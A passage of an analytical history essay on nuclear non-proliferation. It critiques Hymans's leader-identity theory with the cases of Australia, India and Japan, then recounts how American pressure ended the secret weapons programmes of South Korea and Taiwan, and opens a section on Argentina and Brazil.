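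The date of India's decision is the weak point in Hymans's theory. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 under Indira Gandhi, and Hymans concedes that his choice of 1998 is open to question. If the real decision came in 1974, the theory has to account for Gandhi's beliefs, and Vajpayee only finished what she had started. The theory has just two cases of a leader successfully choosing the bomb, so recoding one removes half of its positive evidence. *Divining Nuclear Intentions* (Potter and Mukhatzhanova 2008) ranks Hymans's book among the best research on the subject but finds that it tends to overinterpret evidence.

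The theory also predicts decisions about building the bomb better than it predicts related policies. In 2000, Hymans described Whitlam's outlook as nationalist but not oppositional. According to the table, such a leader should resist the NPT and avoid an American nuclear umbrella, but Whitlam ratified the treaty within weeks of taking office and kept the alliance. Hymans warns that ordinary politics may explain these smaller decisions better than identity.

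### Would Australia have stopped anyway?

Gorton's rise is about as close to an experiment as this subject offers. He took over after an accident removed Holt, when China had been a nuclear power for three years and External Affairs had not changed its advice. Yet within weeks, the case for a bomb received serious consideration at the top of government, apparently for the first time. Gorton's beliefs explain this better than the Chinese threat does, but China was not the only outside pressure. The war in Vietnam was going badly and Britain was leaving Asia, so another prime minister might also have started to look for alternatives.

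Beliefs are much less help in explaining why Gorton could not bring his cabinet to a decision in three years as prime minister. He does not seem to have acted in haste either, since he backed a power station that might supply plutonium later and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty without ratifying it. Hymans may be right that Gorton had already made up his mind and that his colleagues held him back, but on the record his policy is hard to distinguish from hedging. Erlander followed a similar policy in Sweden while he was still undecided.

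Cost would probably have stopped the Jervis Bay reactor under most prime ministers. Official estimates made a bomb look affordable, though the Swiss experience gives reason to distrust such early figures. But Gorton and Baxter dared not argue for the reactor as a source of bombs, so they had to defend it as a power station. Judged as a power station, the CANDU lost to a reactor that was poor at making weapons plutonium. McMahon then found even the power station too expensive. Sweden's programme had stalled in a similar way, over items that had no good civilian justification. Even if Gorton had stayed in office and built his reactor, he might still have had no convenient supply of plutonium.

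There was too little American pressure to explain Australia's restraint. Detection did not matter either, since Baxter told the press in August 1969 that a nuclear industry would let a later government move to weapons "with a minimum of delay". The alliance with the United States mattered because Plimsoll and others were afraid of damaging it, much as Brandt and Bahr were in West Germany. Hymans attributes their caution to identity, specifically a feeling that Australia was too small to defend itself. It is at least as likely that they had thought about the problem and concluded, correctly, that Australia could not afford a force able to survive a Chinese attack. Hymans can reply that Baxter's side knew the same facts, including that Australia was buying American bombers able to carry nuclear weapons, and reached the opposite conclusion.

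Official assessments of the threat from Asia had been softening before Whitlam was elected in 1972, despite resistance from Gorton and McMahon, and the conservative government that followed Whitlam's did not reopen the question of nuclear weapons. This suggests that Australia would have lost interest in the bomb within a few years under almost any leader. But if McMahon had won the election, Australia would have had an unratified NPT and a promising enrichment project with France, which had not joined the treaty and did not much care what its customers did. Whitlam's victory closed off this route to a bomb, which was more plausible than the Jervis Bay reactor because the enrichment plant might have paid for itself.

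### The problem of Japan

Etel Solingen, a political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, explains nuclear choices by a country's ruling coalition and its economic programme. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her book *Nuclear Logics*, she argues that leaders who stay in power by delivering growth through foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would endanger both. Leaders who rely on self-sufficiency and nationalism have less to lose from building it.

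Japan fits her theory more easily than Hymans's. Eisaku Sato, its prime minister from 1964 to 1972, is thought to have privately favoured a Japanese bomb, but Japan did not build one. In Solingen's account, he understood that domestic politics stood in the way. The public detested nuclear weapons, there were institutional restraints, and the governing party had staked its future on economic growth under American protection. The United States was not the main obstacle, since Japan made its crucial decisions in the 1970s, when the alliance was at its weakest and Nixon and other officials were hinting that they could tolerate, or perhaps even welcome, a Japanese bomb. Solingen admits that so many factors favoured restraint that no single one can be credited, but if Sato did want the bomb, his preference did not change the outcome.

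Hymans can answer with his third condition, that the leader must control the state. He expects more oppositional nationalist leaders than nuclear-armed states. He could also say that a Japanese leader who wanted a bomb but felt Japan could not manage without the United States was an oppositional subaltern. His theory does not predict that such a leader would build a bomb.

Either answer might be correct, but each makes the theory harder to refute unless someone establishes a leader's beliefs and power before looking at what he did. Hymans also plays down the condition he needs here. He argues that nuclear agencies usually answer directly to the top leader, even in countries where power is otherwise dispersed, so a cabinet is less of an obstacle than it seems. But Gorton's cabinet stopped him even though the head of the atomic energy commission was on his side.

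## South Korea: a hidden programme stopped by its protector

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s because he doubted that the United States would keep defending his country. He gave up most of it in 1976, after the American government found out and pressured him and his suppliers. Like West Germany, South Korea had American troops and nuclear weapons on its soil and a communist enemy across the border. But South Korea was much poorer and needed American loans to build its reactors.

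The American side is well documented. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017) contains declassified cables from July 1974 to December 1975. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) analyses a June 1978 CIA study released in 2005. There is much less evidence of Park's own thinking. Burr warns that South Korean records of Park's decisions may not exist, and it is unclear what became of his papers after his assassination in 1979.

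### The division that left in 1971

In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided the Blue House, the presidential residence in Seoul, and a few days later North Korea seized an American naval ship, the *Pueblo*. The United States spent a year negotiating for the crew's release, and it took no military action when North Korea attacked an American spy plane in 1969. Early in 1970, President Nixon decided to withdraw an army division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. Park objected strongly. The historian Se Young Jang, whom Burr cites, calls the withdrawal a major catalyst for Park's decision, because it suggested that the United States might abandon South Korea whenever wider American strategy required it. Hayes and Moon put more weight on Nixon's opening to China in 1971, which he made without consulting Seoul.

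The CIA found that the South Korean cabinet had discussed a bomb as early as 1969, so the idea predated the withdrawal. But the timing of the programme is consistent with the withdrawal having prompted it. The division left in 1971, and on 8 September 1972 Park approved a plan for obtaining plutonium, according to Han's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*.

### Buying the parts from different countries

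Oh Won-chul, a presidential secretary, drafted the plan. South Korea would buy two kinds of heavy-water reactor from Canada, the CANDU for electricity and the smaller NRX for research, and a reprocessing plant from France. This would avoid the restriction in its 1956 nuclear agreement with the United States, which banned reprocessing of American-supplied fuel without American consent. According to the Wikipedia article *South Korea and weapons of mass destruction*, the Weapons Exploitation Committee directed the search for a reprocessing plant.

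Talks with the French atomic energy commission began in May 1972. On 12 April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, as Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, recount. South Korean officials called the plant a training facility. American officials calculated that it could separate 20 kg of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, which by the IAEA's measure is enough for two or three bombs:

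20 kg ÷ 8 kg = 2.5

Work on the weapon itself began in 1972, when a lone physicist, helped by an explosives technician, started studying bomb design at the Agency for Defense Development, the military's research body. In December 1974 Park authorised a proper design effort, which became part of Project 890. About fifty people worked on the nuclear warhead, but the CIA judged that quarrels and incompetence kept them from making much progress. A missile team five times as large was converting the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile, to hit ground targets up to 350 km away. When Washington opposed the sale of an American propellant plant, the agency bought the technology from a French company.

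The programme did not get far. By the end of 1976 South Korea had no reprocessing plant and no prototype of the new missile. Nobody in the government had written a study of the arguments for and against nuclear weapons, or worked out who would control them. American estimates of how long South Korea would need to build them differed. In November 1974 officials told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that it could have weapons by 1980 if it violated safeguards. In an intelligence study two months later, the estimate was within ten years.

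### How Washington found out

The first warning came on 30 July 1974, when Philip Habib, the departing American ambassador, reported a "visceral feeling" in his embassy that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. He based this on their growing independence and their doubts about American commitments. A South Korean official had also told the embassy that the defence ministry and the country's intelligence service opposed ratifying the NPT.

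Better evidence arrived that autumn. Richard Lawless, a junior officer at the CIA's Seoul station, discovered that the weapons project had an office in the Blue House, according to Burr. In early November the Canadian ambassador told his American colleague that the South Koreans were eager to buy a research reactor. By 20 November Kissinger's staff had a report that Park told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. Nine days later a French diplomat confirmed to the Americans that France was negotiating the sale of a reprocessing plant. On 2 December the embassy reported a "strong presumption" that South Korea had begun the first phases of a weapons programme.

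Park authorised the full design effort that same month, so Washington knew about the programme before its scientists had done much work on a bomb. The attempts to buy equipment had revealed it. South Korea could hide fifty scientists fairly easily, but to buy reactors and a reprocessing plant it had to approach sellers who were American allies. Park's own remarks to journalists, if reported accurately, would also have made the programme harder to hide.

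### Loans, suppliers and the alliance

In March 1975 the State Department told its embassy that the aim was to hinder South Korea's development of a bomb or delivery system as much as possible. Ambassador Richard Sneider wanted to confront Seoul early and firmly, but others hesitated. In July two members of the National Security Council staff warned that stopping the French plant would not remove South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a bomb. They wrote that the country felt it needed long-term nuclear guarantees, which the United States could not provide. State Department officials also wondered whether Kissinger was reluctant to press a nervous ally too hard.

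Kissinger approved the approach that summer, and Sneider asked Seoul to cancel the plant. He could warn that Congress would otherwise block loans from the Export-Import Bank, a government bank that finances American exports. One was a $275 million loan for a second power reactor at Kori. He could also offer American support for a reprocessing plant shared by several countries in the region.

South Korea refused. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, said that his country could not cancel without losing its credibility with France. He also complained that Japan was doing the same without having joined the NPT. South Korea had ratified the treaty in April, mainly because Canada made this a condition of the CANDU sale, and in September the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the French plant. The Americans were therefore demanding more than the treaty required. When a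 South Korean official offered to let American inspectors in, Myron Kratzer of the State Department replied that the problem was having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all. A state with such a plant could expel the inspectors later.

In October, American diplomats presented the 20 kg figure to the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon. He called the point "devastating" and conceded that his government might have to cancel if Washington insisted. But Lho refused again. On 2 December, Kissinger decided to increase the pressure, first on the prime minister and, if necessary, on Park.

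By then the suppliers were withdrawing. Canada had dropped the NRX sale at Washington's request, since India had used a reactor of that type to make plutonium for its 1974 test. Canada also delayed its nuclear cooperation agreement with Seoul, which the CANDU sale required, to support the American position on the French plant. In France, the atomic energy commission wanted the sale to go ahead, but President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers. He preferred to have South Korea cancel the contract, which would spare him a fight with the nationalists in his own government, so he withheld approval without formally refusing. In December Saint-Gobain told a South Korean official that Giscard doubted the plant's peaceful purpose, and in January 1976 South Korea cancelled the contract.

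Choi and Lee conclude that Park gave up the plant once it was clear that France would not deliver it. The timing supports this, since South Korea had resisted American demands all autumn and yielded within weeks of hearing about Giscard's doubts. But Washington had also spent a year lobbying Giscard, and Hahm's concession in October suggests that the American demands were having some effect in Seoul. The supply-side controls and the threatened penalties worked together, and it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone.

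Park kept Project 890 going for another eleven months. Hayes and Moon write that American officials told senior South Korean officials directly that the programme endangered the alliance. Han says that Kissinger threatened to end the alliance. In Burr's summaries of the cables up to 2 December 1975, Sneider threatens only the loss of loans and future nuclear cooperation, so the threat to the alliance probably came in 1976. South Korea thus fits Gerzhoy's theory of alliance coercion better than West Germany does, although the threat to the alliance is less well documented than the threat to loans and nuclear cooperation.

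In December 1976 Park suspended the whole project. The CIA thought that its poor results and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb made the decision easier. Hayes and Moon give most of the credit to American reassurance. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had visited in August 1975 and promised to keep the nuclear umbrella and stop further troop withdrawals. A year later North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in a dispute over a tree in the border zone. The United States sent warships and flew bombers daily while its troops cut the tree down. Hayes and Moon think this show of force went beyond anything Park had expected, but they are inferring this, as he left few records.

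### What carried on until Chun

American reassurance did not last long. Within a week of taking office in January 1977, President Jimmy Carter ordered a plan to remove American nuclear weapons from South Korea. In March he announced that the troops would leave too, over about five years. South Korean newspapers began to discuss a national bomb, and in September Park's government let the missile engineers resume work. They began test flights in April 1978.

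In a June 1978 study, the CIA found no evidence of bomb design, enrichment, reprocessing or stockpiling. It did find former Project 890 staff working on high explosives, which have ordinary military uses but are also needed to detonate a plutonium bomb. South Korea had also bought lasers that might have been for a small enrichment experiment, which is somewhat at odds with the finding on enrichment. Some of the researchers told themselves that they could obey the Americans and still keep the nuclear option open. The CIA thought the leadership tolerated this hedging because it did not commit anyone to building a weapon.

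Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979, after about 1,500 soldiers had left. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in a bloody coup after Park's death, wanted American recognition for his government. According to Han, Chun closed the atomic energy research institute in September 1980. It reappeared three months later with "Atomic" in its name changed to "Advanced". In 1981 the defence agency dismissed a third of its missile staff. Hayes and Moon date the cuts at the institute to 1981 and say that Chun hoped to win over the Reagan administration. If Han's date is right, the closures began before Reagan was elected, so Chun must have been courting Washington regardless of who was president.

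### Did Park want a bomb?

Some historians think Park used the programme mainly as a bargaining chip. On 12 June 1975 he told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the American umbrella were removed. Choi and Lee argue that his government was willing to stop well before January 1976 and held out to get more in return. Park did get something, since Schlesinger's promises came ten weeks after the interview. South Korea gained much less from the technical talks after the cancellation, and those talks never led to a revised nuclear agreement.

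But Park kept the programme secret for about two years, and a government cannot bargain with a programme that the other side does not know about. The CIA also reported that his staff compared South Korea with Israel, which still received American military aid although many suspected it of building nuclear weapons. They concluded that Washington would object to a South Korean bomb at first but eventually tolerate it.

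The CIA's reading is more convincing than either extreme. It thought that in 1974 Park had decided to acquire the ability to build bombs as a precaution, but had not decided to build them. That explains why he spent money and took risks without anyone planning how to control or use the weapons. Once the Americans knew about the programme, it became useful for bargaining, but it also made him look unreliable to the country whose protection he wanted.

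### The guarantee as cause, lever and remedy

The American guarantee affected every stage of this history. In the earlier rule, B < C + pS, the withdrawal of 1970 raised B, the benefit Park expected from a bomb. The threat to end the alliance raised S, the penalty, and the promises of 1975 and the show of force in 1976 lowered B again. The State Department had first threatened to cancel a loan, which was safer than threatening abandonment because it would have hurt South Korea's power industry without making the country easier to invade. By 1978 South Korea had invested about $5 billion in light-water reactors, largely with Export-Import Bank money, so the penalty was substantial.

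Economic pressure, which had little effect on West Germany, worked in South Korea because the country was poorer and depended on foreign reactors. Lanoszka's point that troops reassure an ally more than promises do fits South Korea well. Carter's plan to withdraw troops revived interest in a bomb in 1977, but the removal of the last American nuclear weapons in 1991–92, when most of the soldiers stayed, did not. South Korea's own forces were also much stronger by then, so the continued troop presence may not explain the whole difference.

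### Two-thirds in favour

North Korea now has nuclear weapons, and most South Koreans say they want their own country to have them too. In a Gallup Korea survey of 1,001 adults on 25–27 August 2026, 65 percent supported this and 30 percent opposed it, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Support was 78 percent among voters for the main conservative party and 60 percent among voters for the governing Democratic Party. Even among people who saw no risk of North Korea starting a war, 58 percent were in favour, so fear of an attack cannot be the only reason.

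Another series of polls, by the East Asia Institute in Seoul, shows how opinion responds to American promises. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026) gives the share who support a South Korean bomb if the North Korean nuclear threat persists:

| Year | Support |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 69.6% |
| 2023 | 58.5% |
| 2024 | 71.4% |
| 2025 | 67.5% |
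| 2026 | 69.1% |

The low figure for 2023 followed the Washington Declaration, in which the two presidents agreed to strengthen extended deterrence. If the declaration caused the fall, its effect lasted about a year. Recent American actions have been less reassuring. The two countries had planned ten days of exercises for August 2026, but President Trump ordered large cuts, according to the Taiwanese news report *韓國民調： 65%支持擁核、近半認同李在明收回「這個」* (詹, 2026).

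The government has not followed public opinion. Officials in Seoul have repeatedly cited the threat of sanctions as a reason not to build a bomb, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (*民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器*, 2026). Hayes and Moon pointed out in 2011 that South Korea would lose its imported reactor fuel and much of its trade if it built one. By Sputnik's account, Gallup asked only whether South Korea should have nuclear weapons and did not mention these consequences. Support might well be lower if it had.

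President Lee Jae-myung still seeks a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons, but he is pursuing self-reliance in other ways. He wants to take back wartime command of South Korean forces from the United States before his term ends in 2030. This could weaken a tie that Park valued, since the joint command created in 1978 made it almost certain that Americans would fight from the first day of a war. In May 2026 his government announced plans for at least three nuclear-powered submarines fuelled by low-enriched uranium.

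South Korea already has much of what it would need for a bomb. Burr cites two estimates from 2016 that it could build one in about 18 months. Its nuclear agreement with the United States, renewed in 2015, relaxed some of the restrictions that Park had tried to get round. Choi and Lee say that the agreement provides for reprocessing and for enrichment up to 20 percent. But in a 1992 declaration with North Korea, South Korea promised not to have reprocessing or enrichment plants. North Korea broke that declaration long ago, though Han wrote in 2018 that South Korea had kept to it.

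## Taiwan: two promises to stop and an informant

Taiwan came under the same American pressure as South Korea in the same years, and gave way to it. In 1976 and 1977 it promised the United States that it would give up reprocessing, and it closed the laboratory that could do it. By the mid-1980s it was secretly building a larger reprocessing plant. It stopped again in 1988, after a senior engineer had spent four years reporting to the CIA, and it has not resumed.

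American cables document the 1970s well. William Burr, who also published the South Korean cables, edited two collections on Taiwan. The evidence for the 1980s comes largely from David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear proliferation. The institute announced his first study, written with Corey Gay, in *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997). In 2018 Albright and Andrea Stricker published a book, which the institute summarises in *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. Ordeman (2023), in *Review Essay*, gave the book two stars out of five.

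### An option to build

Chiang Kai-shek's government had ruled only Taiwan since losing the Chinese civil war in 1949. The United States protected it by treaty and stationed forces on the island. But when communist China tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, Chiang's government doubted that American nuclear forces would deter an attack. According to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, the CIA linked the test directly to the founding of the Chungshan Institute, a military research body. In June 1966 a well-connected historian told the American embassy that Chiang himself was driving a weapons project there, although a vice-minister of defence thought it impractical.

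The military's first plan included buying a reactor from Siemens. The State Department would not block the sale as long as the IAEA could inspect the reactor. According to *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999), the deal apparently collapsed because Chiang's science adviser, Wu Ta-you, talked him out of it. In 1969 the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which the military controlled, bought a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor from Canada instead. It was an NRX, the model South Korea later failed to buy, and it started up in April 1973.

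Such a reactor makes about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year by the IAEA's measure. The CIA estimated two in 1972, presumably because it assumed each bomb would need less plutonium. INER also built a small reprocessing facility, known as the hot laboratory, and a plant that could make twice as much uranium fuel as the reactor needed. The extra capacity would have been useful to operators who planned to change the fuel often, as weapons producers do, although Burr does not draw that conclusion.

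The hot laboratory could produce only small amounts of plutonium, so Taiwan looked for a bigger plant abroad. In 1969 the Nixon administration refused to allow the sale of one. In early 1973 Washington persuaded the West German foreign ministry to stop another sale, and Taiwan then announced that it had decided not to buy. By October Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies. When a visiting American team objected, Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan said his government had "definitely dropped" the idea.

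The CIA concluded in 1972 that Taiwan wanted to be able to make and test a nuclear device. It doubted that Taiwan would go on to build weapons, which might provoke China and alienate the United States. *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (Farley, 2019) gives a similar account, in which Taiwan had not decided to build a bomb but wanted to be able to build one within a few months, presumably too quickly for Beijing or Washington to stop it. This was hedging, like Park's programme in South Korea.

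### The pledge of 1976 and the demands of 1977

In the summer of 1976 the American government received reports that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant. Discoveries by the IAEA's head of safeguards, Rudolph Rometsch, also raised concern about secret reprocessing work at INER. In September the State Department said it had "conclusive evidence" of a secret effort to acquire the technology, and Ambassador Leonard Unger demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. On 12 September Taiwan's government replied that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Chiang Ching-kuo, the premier and Chiang Kai-shek's son, gave Unger the same assurance in person, and his cabinet published a similar statement.

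In October Chiang offered to let American scientists live in Taiwan at his government's expense and work anywhere in its nuclear programme. Unger preferred occasional visits by expert teams, partly because stationing Americans there might imply that Washington was dissatisfied with the IAEA's inspectors.

Within four months Washington had reason to doubt the pledge. In January 1977 it learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. Then an inspector, probably from the IAEA, found that the pond where the reactor's used fuel cooled had an exit that safeguards did not cover. Staff could have taken fuel through it to a hidden plant, though the inspectors found no evidence that they had. An American team concluded that much of INER's work had "far greater relevance" to nuclear explosives than to electricity (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*).

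In March 1977 the Carter administration demanded much more than an end to reprocessing. It wanted Taiwan to:

- place all present and future nuclear plants under its nuclear agreement with the United States
- give up uranium enrichment and heavy-water production
- suspend the reactor and send its plutonium to the United States
- avoid any work that consultations with Washington showed could help to make a nuclear explosive.

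*The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) reports that the State Department sent its embassy a draft of the reply it expected from Taiwan. Chiang accepted the basic demands in April. Taiwan ended the Dutch deal, closed the hot laboratory and suspended the reactor. The official reason for the shutdown was routine maintenance, and only a few INER officials knew this was a cover story.

The reactor restarted in 1978 under stricter conditions. That summer another American team found that a scientist at a national research institute had been working on enriching uranium with lasers. The team's suspicions centred on the Chungshan Institute, whose director did not want the visitors there and did not support his government's statements against weapons work. Washington warned that it could not keep supporting export licences for Taiwan's nuclear power programme if its suspicions continued, according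 to The Diplomat. Chiang, more annoyed than Unger had ever seen him, complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but within a week he promised in writing that his government had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons.

### Why the promise failed

Chiang's promises did not reduce the threat from China, and Taiwan was losing its protector. At the start of 1979 the United States recognised the communist government in Beijing instead of the one in Taipei, and its defence treaty with Taiwan was due to expire. Unger had warned two years earlier that Taiwan's nuclear conduct would probably depend on how safe it felt. On 10 January 1979 the embassy reported that a senior official had told a defence symposium that Taiwan needed nuclear weapons and "need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the symposium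 disagreed with him. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act that year, but an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2019) calls it a poor substitute for an alliance. The United States had given South Korea new promises along with the pressure, but it was withdrawing from Taiwan even as it applied pressure there.

Cheating also looked possible, because Taiwan still had the reactor and most of its used fuel. The two governments had agreed to convert the reactor to low-enriched uranium, which posed less risk, and to send the used fuel to the United States. Officials were still discussing "next steps" on the conversion in November 1986 and delays in moving the fuel in October 1987, according to the titles of State Department papers listed in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014). The 1977 agreement also left Taiwan room to interpret what it allowed, Albright and Stricker found,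 although it forced the scientists to stop designing weapons for a time.

Taiwan's leaders also had little reason to fear the penalty for being caught. American officials had confronted them in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978, and each time new assurances were enough to prevent a break. Taiwan lost the use of its reactor for some months, but the cables Burr published do not show Washington cutting off arms or reactor fuel. In the earlier rule, B < C + pS, the chance of detection p was high, but the penalty S, though large in principle, was smaller in practice.

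### A second programme and a source inside it

In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the chief of the general staff, ordered INER to become able to produce nuclear weapons in three to six months. According to Albright and Stricker, that was as long as the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack. Taiwan was too small for an underground test, and its leaders ruled out a test at sea for political reasons, so the scientists relied on computer simulations and experiments with conventional explosives. They were designing a small bomb that a Taiwanese-built fighter could carry in a modified fuel tank. The United States had prevented Taiwan from building suitable ballistic missiles but had inadvertently helped it develop the fighter. Like South Korea's government, Taiwan's seems to have had no clear plan for using the weapon. It apparently expected to deter China just by announcing that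 it had one.

The programme still needed plutonium, so Taiwan began building a secret separation plant. It was much larger than the hot laboratory and could have extracted plutonium from the Canadian reactor's fuel.

Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, knew about much of this work. An army officer, he had joined the Chungshan Institute in 1967, trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and returned to Taiwan in 1977 with a doctorate in nuclear engineering. He then led the development of computer codes that simulated nuclear explosions. In a CNN interview published in March 2025, he said that the students Taiwan sent to America all knew they were there to learn skills for weapons work, though nobody had put this in writing. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* gives Chang's account of his recruitment. A man claiming to work for a nuclear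 power company invited him to lunch in 1969 or 1970, and Chang declined. CIA agents approached him again during a trip to the United States in 1980, and he agreed to talk. After a lie-detector test and some occasional tasks, he became an informant in 1984. A case officer called "Mark" met him every few months at safehouses around Taipei and asked him to confirm intelligence, describe INER's projects and photograph documents.

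Albright and Stricker conclude that one or more spies other than Chang probably supplied American intelligence in the 1970s, and they reject the common account that the CIA recruited him as a student. The United States therefore had sources in both rounds, but Chang could report on the details of the work. Taiwan always had a civilian explanation for its research, and Albright told Cheung that American officials had not known how to disprove it until Chang gave them evidence that Taiwan could not deny.

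### The shutdown of 1988

The CIA took Chang and his family to the United States in early January 1988. Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, died on 13 January. Cheung writes that the Reagan administration used his death to press his successor, Lee Teng-hui. Albright and Stricker date the American decision to 1987, when officials knew that Chiang was dying and feared that Hau would try to take power during the transition from martial law to democracy and order a bomb. This account fits the dates better, since Chang had already left when Chiang died. Farley writes that the CIA also removed Chang because his information was so specific that Taiwan's security services could have identified him, and a trial would have embarrassed both governments.

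This time the United States demanded both a promise and the removal of Taiwan's means of making plutonium. Lee had to sign another memorandum renouncing nuclear weapons research. Taiwan shut down the Canadian reactor, stopped building the separation plant and filled the plant with concrete. Filling it took 50 lorries and most of the island's concrete output for a day. American specialists supervised the removal of the heavy water and used fuel. Chang's role soon became public. In March the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) relayed a *New York Times* report that named him as the source and noted that Taiwan had repeatedly denied any plan to produce nuclear weapons.

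### How close Taiwan came

The estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Time to a bomb |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1972 | No deliverable weapon before 1978 |
| CIA, 1974 | About five years to a device |
| Hau's order, 1985 | Three to six months after a decision, as a target |
| Later study of the position in early 1988 | One or two years |
| Experts quoted in 1999 | Possibly within a year |

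When the programme ended, Taiwan had not separated any plutonium in the new facility, according to Burr, so it could not yet have met Hau's target. One or two years is a more plausible estimate, because Taiwan still had to finish the plant and the fighter was not ready. Experts cited by Cheung say that the programme was near completion, which may be true of the design work. A senior officer's later statement that Taiwan had achieved a controlled nuclear reaction is little evidence of progress towards a weapon, because any working reactor produces one.

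The last figure in the table, from the Taipei Times (1999), is hard to accept because Taiwan no longer had the reactor or the separation plant by then. Albright and Stricker thought in 2018 that rebuilding the infrastructure and finding the staff would take several years.

### Why the second promise held

Taiwan's dependence on the United States explains why it gave in, but it was already dependent in 1977. It relied on the United States for arms and for the enriched uranium that fueled its power stations, and after 1979 it no longer had a defense treaty with Washington. Albright and Stricker argue that if Taiwan had refused in 1988, it would have risked losing its nuclear fuel, important imports for its industry and armed forces, and the support of its closest partner.

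More importantly, Taiwan could no longer restart in secret. It had lost the reactor, the heavy water and the separation plant, and its used fuel was removed over the next few years. American inspectors gained access to almost any site. New rules banned nuclear research in military programmes and secret military research in nuclear programmes, which made it harder to disguise weapons work as other research.

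Chiang's death probably helped too. Lee, a reformer who had not spent years defending the programme, took office just as Washington could prove that it existed. But Chiang had also yielded whenever the Americans pressed him directly, so his death may have mattered less for the promise than for what happened afterwards, when a more open political system would have made another secret programme harder to hide.

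Taiwan kept its promise even though China became a greater threat. During a crisis with China in 1995–96, Lee proposed reviving the programme, then said within days that Taiwan would definitely not build nuclear weapons. Albright and Stricker infer that a state may give up such a programme before its security problem is solved. Taiwan's case supports this, but they concede that few countries face pressure as extreme as Taiwan did.

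### What Chang says, and what his critics say

Chang maintains that he acted for the people of Taiwan. He told Cheung that he took seriously a warning from the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that China would use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. He also said that he regarded people on both sides of the strait as Chinese and did not want a war between them. In 2017 he said he had also feared that ambitious politicians would use the weapons, Focus Taiwan reported. Washington had a similar concern about Hau. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 strengthened his conviction, but he had already been an informant for two years. Chang was recalling these events decades later and had a reputation to defend, though the danger he describes was real enough that the CIA had raised it in 1972.

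His critics say he had no right to make the choice for Taiwan. Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies at Tamkang University, calls him a traitor and argues that the weapons would have helped Taiwan bargain with Beijing. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2021) names his defection as one reason Taiwan has no nuclear deterrent. Farley grants that a bomb might have made war less likely, and points out that ending the programme kept Taiwan dependent on American protection that now looks uncertain.

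Albright replies that a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have led Washington to reduce its support. Su Tzu-yun, of a Taiwanese defence research institute, says that precision missiles can now destroy an invasion force as it lands, which is what the planners wanted tactical nuclear weapons to do. The complaint that Chang acted alone is harder to answer, but the officials who ran the programme had not consulted the public either. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987, and its government was telling both citizens and foreigners that the research was peaceful.

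## Argentina and Brazil: two rivals who opened their programmes to each other

In the late 1970s Argentina and Brazil were both secretly working on the technology to make bomb material. Both refused to join the NPT, and each had plans for a war against the other. Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, neither relied on a protector that could force it to stop. Yet in 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and neither has built a bomb.

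Much of the evidence comes from a meeting in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012, where seven former diplomats and officials answered historians' questions with declassified cables in front of them. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) contains the transcript and warns that the witnesses tended to describe a smoother process than the cables show, partly because both governments use the success of their cooperation to argue against stricter outside controls.

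### Pilcaniyeu and the parallel programme

Argentina's secret enrichment plant was at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. Argentine officials said they turned to enrichment because the Carter administration had cut off uranium for a reactor Argentina was building in Peru. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method than the centrifuge. Compressors force uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster. In February 1979 Argentina also began building a reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, so it was pursuing both routes to bomb material. The military government announced its success at Pilcaniyeu in November 1983, just before it handed power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín.

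Brazil had hoped to buy enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany, but in 1978 the United States persuaded the West Germans to withhold it. From 1979 the Brazilian army, navy and air force each ran their own laboratories, some of them secret and outside IAEA inspection, in what Brazilians called the parallel programme. The programme obtained small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China and centrifuge parts and blueprints from Europe. Its core funding came from a deal with Iraq, which supplied oil in return for yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore. Brazil announced in September 1987 that it could enrich uranium, and the navy's centrifuge site at Aramar, in São Paulo state, became the centre of that work.

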